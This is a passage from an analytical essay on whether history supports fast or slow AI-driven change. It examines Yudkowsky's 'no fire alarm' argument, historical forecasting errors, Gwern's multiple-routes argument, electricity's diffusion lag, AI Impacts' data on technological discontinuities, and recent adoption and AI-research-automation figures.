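The best-known modern version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students on their own responded 75 per cent of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky attributes the inaction to fear of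 looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

He argues that no event will ever serve this purpose for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, because somebody can always explain away the latest achievement. He adds that history shows even people about to make a breakthrough may think it is decades away. His two main examples are Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Enrico Fermi in 1939.

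Wright's remark exists in at least three versions, all recollections. Yudkowsky uses the one in which flight was fifty years away, which *Great Aviation Quotes* traces to a speech Wright gave in Paris on 5 November 1908. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes a written account in which he had predicted that people would fly, "but that it would not be within our lifetime". His brother Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years. The first two versions roughly agree, since Wilbur was 34 at the time, and the third is probably an exaggeration.

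Wilbur made the remark at the end of a bad season. The brothers' new glider had produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they went home thinking the experiments had failed. He was discouraged rather than sceptical: two years earlier he had told the Smithsonian Institution that he was convinced human flight was possible, and he was soon back at work. The brothers made their first powered flight in December 1903. In Paris, Wilbur said the mistake had led him to avoid all predictions, though in the same speech he called it certain that the future of aviation "will be magnificent".

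Fermi's case is weaker. Yudkowsky writes that three years before Fermi oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, he was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain one. The figure comes from a conversation that Szilard recalled about twenty years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, asked Fermi about the chain reaction, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When asked to explain, Fermi called it a remote possibility and put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if they might die of it.

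The number is right, but Fermi was giving a probability, not denying that a chain reaction was possible, and a single case can't show that his estimate was unreasonable. He had also thought of the chain reaction independently of Szilard. Within weeks he was running an experiment that helped to show that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he admits he has lost the source, so the claim isn't reliable enough to repeat.

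Szilard and Fermi disagreed about how to act on a small probability. Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and keeping the research secret.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power in a speech to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. A summary in *Nature* five days later reported that he called hopes for it "the merest moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that Rutherford limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal", and that Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him.

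Rutherford was right with that limit, because physicists in 1933 split atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all of these missed, so they used far more energy than they released. But Szilard's editors also quote a biography in which Rutherford says that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, which was wrong. Yudkowsky describes him as dismissing energy from fission, but that can't be correct, because nobody discovered fission until December 1938.

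Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers. While crossing Southampton Row in London, he thought of the route Rutherford had missed. If one neutron could split an atom that released two neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the number would double at every step. About 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because Wells's novel had shown him what a chain reaction could lead to.

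Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. Other physicists showed little interest. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were writing up their evidence that uranium splits, which was the discovery he needed. Szilard had foreseen the chain reaction, but he judged its timing no better than the sceptics did.

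### What a denial is worth

Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so an expert's "fifty years" is little evidence of which it is. He doesn't claim that "fifty years" means two, and he accepts that people also said fifty years when it was fifty years.

Suppose, for illustration, that experts say "decades away" about 95 per cent of the inventions that really are decades away, and about 80 per cent of those that will arrive within five years. Someone who starts with a 10 per cent chance of arrival within five years should drop to about 8.6 per cent after hearing experts say "decades away". The experts' denial is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make an early arrival any more likely, so someone who discounts it is left with their original estimate.

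Clarke's law goes further, since it treats a denial as a sign that the thing is possible. His evidence is a collection of mistaken denials, which leaves out the correct ones because they are less interesting. For example, the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual-motion machines in 1775, and nobody has built a working one since. Isaac Asimov later proposed a corollary that when the public fervently supports an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

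Overly optimistic forecasts are just as easy to find. In 1965, seven years after his chess forecast, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Rutherford had been too pessimistic about atomic power, but Lewis Strauss, head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, was too optimistic in 1954 when he expected the next generation to have electricity too cheap to meter.

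Yudkowsky's better evidence is a question he once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The record was then 50 to 60 per cent. The Winograd forecast seems to have held, but not for long. Systems scored a little over 70 per cent in early 2019 and about 90 per cent that summer. Researchers who are this unsure about the next two years have little basis for confidence about what will or won't be possible in thirty.

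Yudkowsky also wrote in 2017 that people might find it socially acceptable to call AGI ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets now point to the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. So either AGI is close, or Yudkowsky misjudged how long people would wait before making such forecasts.

### Ruling out every route

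In the 2014 essay *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern complains that critics treat a technology as a chain in which every link must hold, so they find a weak link and declare the whole thing impossible. But engineers can get past a weak link in ways the critics did not foresee, by replacing it, working around it or changing the problem so that they no longer need it. A critic of the Wright brothers could have shown that their machine would never fly like a bird, but that would not have shown that it couldn't fly.

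Suppose a technology needs three steps, and engineers have four possible methods for each step, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. If they can try only one method per step, the chance of completing all three steps is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. If they can try all four, the chance of completing any one step is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, and the chance of completing all three rises to about 44 per cent.

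That result depends heavily on the methods being independent. Suppose instead that each step has an even chance of meeting an unnoticed obstacle that defeats all four methods. Without one, each method works 60 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of working is still 30 per cent. The chance of completing all three steps, however, falls to 12 per cent. A forecaster who allows for unseen routes should therefore also allow for unseen obstacles.

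Gwern's leading example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and developed several ways of producing bomb material at once. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium made in reactors released too many stray neutrons for the gun-type bomb they had designed, so they had to abandon that design. A smaller group had been working on setting off the bomb by crushing the plutonium with explosives, and that method worked. The Apollo programme, his other example, is a weaker one, because NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon and then chose one in 1962.

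Both projects also succeeded, which is why people remember them. Physicists have been trying to get power from nuclear fusion since the 1950s, using several kinds of magnetic container and lasers. Despite many approaches and plenty of money, no fusion plant yet supplies electricity. All the approaches share the problem of controlling an extremely hot gas.

Gwern accepts that some step-by-step doubts are sound. A goal that breaks the laws of physics is impossible by any route, and some technologies depend on one step for which nobody has an alternative. But critics can misapply even a correct proof. Computer scientists have shown that predicting how a protein folds is extremely hard in the worst case, which led some people to expect that nobody would solve the problem well. Real proteins are not the worst case, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicted the structures of most proteins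 in the field's main contest.

### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most thorough reply. It estimates the chance that AI will be doing nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, by 2043. It gives a probability for every step, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. Ari Allyn-Feuer develops AI for the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders works at OpenAI.

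| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
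| AI doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". To reach even 10 per cent, the ten steps would need to average about 79 per cent. They also cite Gwern's essay and reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes. For instance, any algorithm that works would meet the table's requirement.

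That defence is fair for some steps and poor for others. AI could change economic life enormously through office work and research before anyone builds good robots, though that would not meet the definition Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. Leaving out all five rows for wars and other interruptions raises the total only to about 1 per cent, so those rows matter less than they might seem to. The hardest step is running cost, where they argue from the physics of semiconductors, which is the kind of argument Gwern accepts. But they are also unsure, by a factor of 10,000 in either direction, how much computing AGI needs, and physics can't settle that.

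A total as low as 0.4 per cent also fails to account for the chance that the framework is wrong. If someone puts that chance at one in ten, and thinks the true probability would then be 30 per cent, their combined estimate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.4, or about 3.4 per cent. This is more than eight times higher, and 3 of the 3.4 percentage points come from the possibility of error.

Gwern's argument also changes when the forecast has a deadline. He suggests extending trends by twenty years and calls that a minor error of timing in the grand scheme of things. One successful route is enough for a technology to arrive eventually, but to meet a deadline that route must also succeed in time, and all the routes may be delayed by a lack of the same chips, money or permission.

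### Knowing the destination but not the route

In the third argument, the unpredictability of inventions hardly matters. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1983 that machines more intelligent than people were inevitable, and that events after their arrival, a point he called the singularity, would be beyond human understanding. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him as writing that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was not important.

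Ten years later Vinge gave three reasons to expect it. Technology was accelerating, intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, and competition would stop anyone from holding back. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he forecast ends in a few years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a fuller explanation. He accepts that every technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. But he argues that when one technology levels off, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and that the series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth. He expects this growth to lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. On this view, someone in 1940 could have known that computing would keep getting cheaper without foreseeing the transistor.

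Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks he has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for endless growth. The usual formula for such a curve is:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Well below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to exponential growth. When the real curve reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11 per cent higher. After the exponential doubles three more times, it is nearly twice as high as the real curve. So the two men can disagree completely about the future while looking at the same history.

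Modis has the same problem in reverse, because early data are a poor guide to where growth will level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of people. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising, though they grant that Modis didn't offer the forecast as strict science. Growth in a percentage must eventually fit an S-curve because it can't pass 100, but they see no reason why the whole history of technology should have a known limit.

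Critics of Kurzweil say he turns a pattern in computer chips into a law of the universe, which he traces back to the Big Bang. A forecast by the historian Henry Adams in the 1900s shows the danger of generalising this way. Adams noticed how quickly coal production was doubling, generalised this into a law of acceleration and extended the law to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. Coal production was a reasonable measure of industrial progress when he wrote, but it no longer was a century later.

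Fisher and Severini also cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This objection is weaker than it looks, because companies kept chips improving at a steady rate for decades by hiring more researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their finding does mean that growth depends on a rapidly increasing supply of research, and the dispute is about whether AI can provide it.

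Some technological outcomes are easier to foresee than others. *Are Technologies Inevitable* collects arguments for and against inevitability. The number of possible technologies is probably vast, and those with an early lead tend to keep it, so a second run of history might look quite different. But the useful technologies may be few, and inventors can probably discover the basic regularities of nature in many ways. A nuclear chain reaction is one of those regularities, so any society with good enough physics would probably have found it. How people use a device depends much more on prices and habits.

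A correct forecast of what a technology will eventually do doesn't establish how quickly it will get there. Gwern observes in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often surprisingly good at seeing that something is possible and desirable, but far less successful at predicting when it will happen. The videophone planners are a clear example. Someone who is certain that machines will one day exceed human intelligence still needs separate evidence that the change will take a few years rather than several decades.

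Vinge's point about competition is the part of his case that could become true because people believe it. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The forecast therefore partly describes choices that companies and governments are making and could change.

### What present evidence adds

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, objects that history contains no true singularity, only rapid changes that societies eventually learned to govern. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out a first singularity. His five tests of present conditions are more useful. He asks whether AI's performance still follows its trends, whether systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether audits still reduce harm. He also asks whether chips, energy and data still limit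 progress, and whether jobs, schools and laws can adapt within years. The test about trends has a weakness, because change can be very fast and still predictable, as the doubling of neutrons in Szilard's chain reaction was.

Scores on some AI tests have certainly jumped. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a test made up of environments that people can solve completely. The best AI system then scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation reported 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and, with its standard set-up, about 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

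However, a test score can jump even when ability grows at a constant rate. If most problems on a test are about equally hard, scores stay near zero until systems reach that level and then rise steeply. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it finds that growth in the index nearly doubled after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is about the same pace, so the index shows fast progress but no discontinuity in 2026.

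Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would matter more, because that is the feedback Vinge described. Sarma and colleagues call it the indicator most relevant to rapid gains, in a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

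A share of 26 per cent need not speed research up much. If AI did that part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74 per cent as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 80 per cent it would go five times as fast, and at 95 per cent twenty times. If the remaining human work can't go any faster, progress could look fairly ordinary until AI does nearly everything and then speed up abruptly, which is a better reason to expect little warning than any story about Fermi.

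It is uncertain whether the share will keep rising. In September 2026, the magazine Exame reported on a paper in which more than 20 researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing research projects of several months by mid-2028. The technology writer Ramez Naam is doubtful. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

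Sarma and colleagues argue that people who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26 per cent isn't directly comparable with that threshold, since leading a task under supervision may fall well short of automating it. The companies could agree on a standard measure, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the results because competitors and regulators would also see them.

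## When the history is used to argue for slow change

The gas story is just as useful to people who expect AI to change the world slowly. Volta was firing his pistol by 1777, and Honold's high-voltage spark plug appeared 125 years later, in 1902. They can argue that if important inventions take that long to matter, nobody alive today has much reason to expect a sudden upheaval.

But those 125 years are the time between two inventions, not a diffusion lag (the time between an invention and its wide use), because there was no demand for spark plugs in 1800. Once petrol engines and reliable ignition existed, cars spread quickly. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and about 8 million in 1920. The delay is therefore more than a century if counted from Volta, but less than twenty years if counted from Honold. A better argument for slow change needs dates for the spread of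 an invention that people already knew was useful.

### Electricity in the factory

The economic historian Paul David found such a case in electric power. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990) replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that someone in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity that drove factory machines. Both figures took about twenty more years to reach 50 per cent.

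David notes that far-sighted engineers at the turn of the century already expected electricity to transform factories, shops and homes. They were right, but most of the transformation was still decades away, so the delay was not due to a failure to foresee the use.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes what had to change inside the factory. It happened in four stages:

1. **Direct drive.** A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling for the whole length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.
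2. **Electric line shaft drive, from about 1883.** Owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.
3. **Group drive, from the 1890s.** Several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This reduced friction and let the owner switch off a group that wasn't needed.
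4. **Unit drive, widely from the 1920s.** Each machine had its own motor, so the shafts and belts could go.

Most of the benefit came with the last stage. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows under a shaft, so materials moved through faster and with less handling. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

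Owners had a sensible reason to wait. Suppose an old steam-driven factory costs $100,000 a year to run and a new electric one would cost $80,000. If the new building costs $300,000 and capital costs 10 per cent a year, the owner would pay $30,000 a year to save $20,000, so it makes sense to keep the old factory until it wears out. An owner who has to build anyway will choose the electric design, so electric factories spread about as fast as old ones need replacing.

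Productivity growth rose abruptly once the new factories arrived. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to the capital and labour used) had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. According to figures that Devine reprints, American factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with about 5 per cent fewer hours of work.

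These dates can support either side of the argument. Nearly forty years passed between the first electric motor in a factory and the surge in productivity, but the surge took only a decade, and earlier statistics showed little sign of it. Someone who concluded from those statistics in 1915 that electricity had been oversold would have looked wrong by 1925.

The forty-year delay was also not inherent to electricity. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the surge. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were emigrating to the United States, but the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker. Electricity from large power stations had also become much cheaper. If labour had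 been expensive and power cheap in 1900, the surge might have come sooner.

David expected computers to follow a similar course. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he called himself a cautious optimist and argued that the necessary changes in equipment, skills, organisation and law typically take "decades, rather than years". He used the term "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, for the mistake of seeing the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. The term fits AT&T's Picturephone planners well.

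His optimism was partly justified. American output per hour grew by only 0.83 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996. Growth then rose to nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade, before falling to roughly half that from the mid-2000s. So computers did eventually raise measured productivity growth, but for a much shorter time than the comparison with electricity suggested.

The choice of electricity as the comparison is also open to question. Economists call electricity a general purpose technology, one with many uses, much room for improvement and strong links to other inventions. David and Wright complain that other economists' lists of these technologies have grown so long that they may include more than history could have contained. Someone can pick from such a list to get the lag they want, such as electricity for a long lag or the internet for a short one.

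### Are the lags getting shorter?

Measuring many technologies by the same method avoids that choice. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars, electricity and computers. They used the shape of each technology's later growth in a country to estimate when it had arrived there. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention. They estimated that differences in these lags explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

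The 45-year average hides a strong trend toward faster adoption. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while personal computers took about 15 years. Adoption lags shrank by roughly four years for each decade later a technology was invented. Using the average as a forecast for AI therefore ignores one of the study's main findings.

The trend may be somewhat exaggerated. A technology invented in 1990 can't show a lag of more than 13 years in data that end in 2003, because countries that adopted it later are missing. Comin and Hobijn also measured when a technology arrived, and a country may have a few telephones for decades before most people have one. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that arrival lags in rich and poor countries had become more alike, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. Both findings could apply to AI, which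 might reach every country within months but have little effect in most of them for years.

### How rare are jumps?

Another argument for slow change is that technology rarely leaps ahead of its trend. The best-known evidence is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, such as ship size, bridge length, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs.

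AI Impacts measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later somebody reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years, and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly departed from the earlier trend and wasn't noise in poor data.

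They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, because one event can appear in several trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 | Four taller pyramids in about a century, then no new record until 1311 |
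| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | The ship lost money carrying passengers |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | It worked for about a month |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Lasting service |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Little military success |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351, for military loads | Regular passenger service by aeroplane in 1939 |
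| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 | It became the world's busiest road bridge |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | A change in how great powers fight |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load | About 500 | Warning times fell from hours to minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which it works | 140 | Rapid further records |

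About a third of the trends (12 of 38) contained at least one large, robust jump. That share is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and it calls the result a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports 12 big discontinuities in a separate count of 50 technologies. If a third of those survived closer checking, the share would be 8 per cent, which the post suggests may still be too high.

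The yearly rate is more useful for a forecast, but it depends on how the average is taken. Grace gives about 0.1 per cent a year for a typical trend, or about 2 per cent over twenty years. Pooling the years from all the trends gives around 0.02 per cent a year, mainly because a few trends include thousands of years of poor ancient records.

The trends closest to AI were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs never made ten years' worth of progress in a single jump. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that comparison is weak because there were only two earlier years of results.

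The choice of measure also affects the count. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power by weight but not clearly one in explosive power per dollar. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter objects that measures like the second seem designed to make the bomb disappear from the record. The objection is fair if the question is whether a single aircraft could suddenly destroy a city, but a finance ministry choosing between bombs and shells in 1946 would have needed to know explosive power per dollar.

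Change can be fast even if jumps are rare. A jump is a departure from a trend, and the trend may already be steep. If AI did 1 per cent of some kind of work this year and its share doubled every year, it would do 64 per cent after six years without leaving the trend. The table also shows that a large jump can have little effect, since the *Great Eastern* was a jump of about four centuries and hardly changed shipping.

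Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. The printing press shortened the doubling time for book production from 104 years to 43, although the jump in output wasn't clear enough to count as robust. She warns that this pattern was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old trend.

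Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, they were roughly four times as fast as the best liners. Similarly, in a job that requires a long series of correct steps, AI might improve steadily at each step and still be useless for the whole job until its error rate falls low enough.

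### AI as a normal technology

The most influential case for slow change from AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will be adopted as fast as people and institutions can change, so its economic and social effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

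They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem.

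Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether adoption is really faster than it used to be. An August 2024 survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, which had spread faster than personal computers did in their early years. But most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Trying a free website is also a much smaller commitment than buying a computer was in the early 1980s.

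*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published that September, stressed that releasing a capability doesn't mean that people use it. The month before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given figures that illustrate this. Fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users used its slower and more capable reasoning models on a given day before GPT-5 was released, and 7 per cent did within days of the release. The figure rose largely because the product now chose the model for users, so a small design change removed a good part of the lag between release and use.

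Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project argue against them in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They say that many workers start using AI without waiting for their employers, and that slow users may not matter much. If AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, the technology could become far more powerful while hospitals are still testing an older version. This couldn't happen in the factories David studied, because electric motors couldn't design better motors.

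The two sides later found more agreement than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until a much more capable system arrives, and that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how likely this is and how soon it might happen, and the history of electricity can't settle that.

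### Users, firms and profits

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by November 2023 and about 800 million by October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population less than three years after its launch. Electric light had reached only 3 per cent of American homes two decades after Edison's bulb. But electric lamps needed power stations and wiring, while ChatGPT's users already had the phones, computers and internet connections it requires. The weekly figures also include people who used ChatGPT only once that week.

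Business use is growing more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in any business function. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share saying yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Older figures aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI use in producing goods and services. The share counts a small bakery the same as a large bank, and a firm that drafts an occasional letter with AI the same as one that has reorganised around it.

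Four points in eight months is six points a year. If that pace continued, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. Electric motors took twenty years to go from 5 per cent of the power used in factories to 50 per cent, but that measures the share of power, not the share of factories. If the Census Bureau had asked factories in 1899 whether they used any electricity at all, the share saying yes would probably have been much higher than 5 per cent. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that AI is spreading faster than electricity did.

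*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on profits before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent.

A flat share looks like Solow's paradox again, though profit is a poor measure of productivity. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by a tenth and competition forces them all to lower their prices, customers get the benefit and profits stay about the same. The figure also comes from managers' answers to a survey, and "any effect" could be tiny or enormous. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which retells David's argument, adds that a new technology can seem to reduce productivity at first, because firms are paying for equipment and training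 that haven't yet produced anything.

The figures fit the early stages of David's story fairly well, since people have the new technology but most firms haven't yet reorganized their work around it. They fit the start of a fast change about equally well, because in both cases use would come before profits.

### Can AI supply its own complementary inventions?

The benefits of electricity were delayed until there were complementary inventions of the kind Rosenberg emphasised. People who expect faster change reply that AI may produce its own. It can already write software and draft training materials, and a more capable system might work out how a company should reorganise.

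Going by David and Wright's account, an AI system in 1900 could have shortened only parts of the electrical delay. It could have suggested single-storey factories and unit drive, and perhaps designed better motors, but it could not have made owners scrap buildings that still worked, or raised the price of labour by ending immigration. It might have helped to plan regional power networks, but the power companies also needed permission and investors.

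Suppose a change takes twenty years, with eight spent working out new methods and then twelve spent replacing equipment, retraining people and changing the rules. If AI did the first part in one year, the change would still take thirteen. For the whole change to take five years, the second part would have to shrink from twelve years to four. That may be realistic in some office work, where the equipment is mostly software that a firm can replace quickly, but it is much harder to imagine in house-building or surgery.

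A new company can also avoid part of the delay by starting with the new methods, as an owner building a factory in the 1920s could. If new firms organised around AI could do the same work much more cheaply, they wouldn't need to persuade established firms to change, though they would still need customers, licences and enough trust to win important work. How quickly such firms take business from established competitors would be better evidence in this dispute than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

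### What ignorance supports

Our inability to foresee what an invention will lead to is a reason to doubt confident forecasts that AI will transform the world, but also confident forecasts that it won't. Some people draw only the first conclusion from the gas story. Yet James Lovelock couldn't conceive of any hazard from CFCs in 1973, and his failure to imagine one was weak evidence that none existed.

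Fisher and Severini divide each side into strong and weak versions. A strong "transformationalist" thinks that AI will inevitably transform society, while a weak one thinks only that it probably will. They argue that the strong version carries a heavy burden of proof. A sceptic who is certain that AI won't transform society should carry a similar burden. If history shows that we can't know what will happen, it rules out both strong positions and leaves the weak ones, which differ only over how likely the transformation is.

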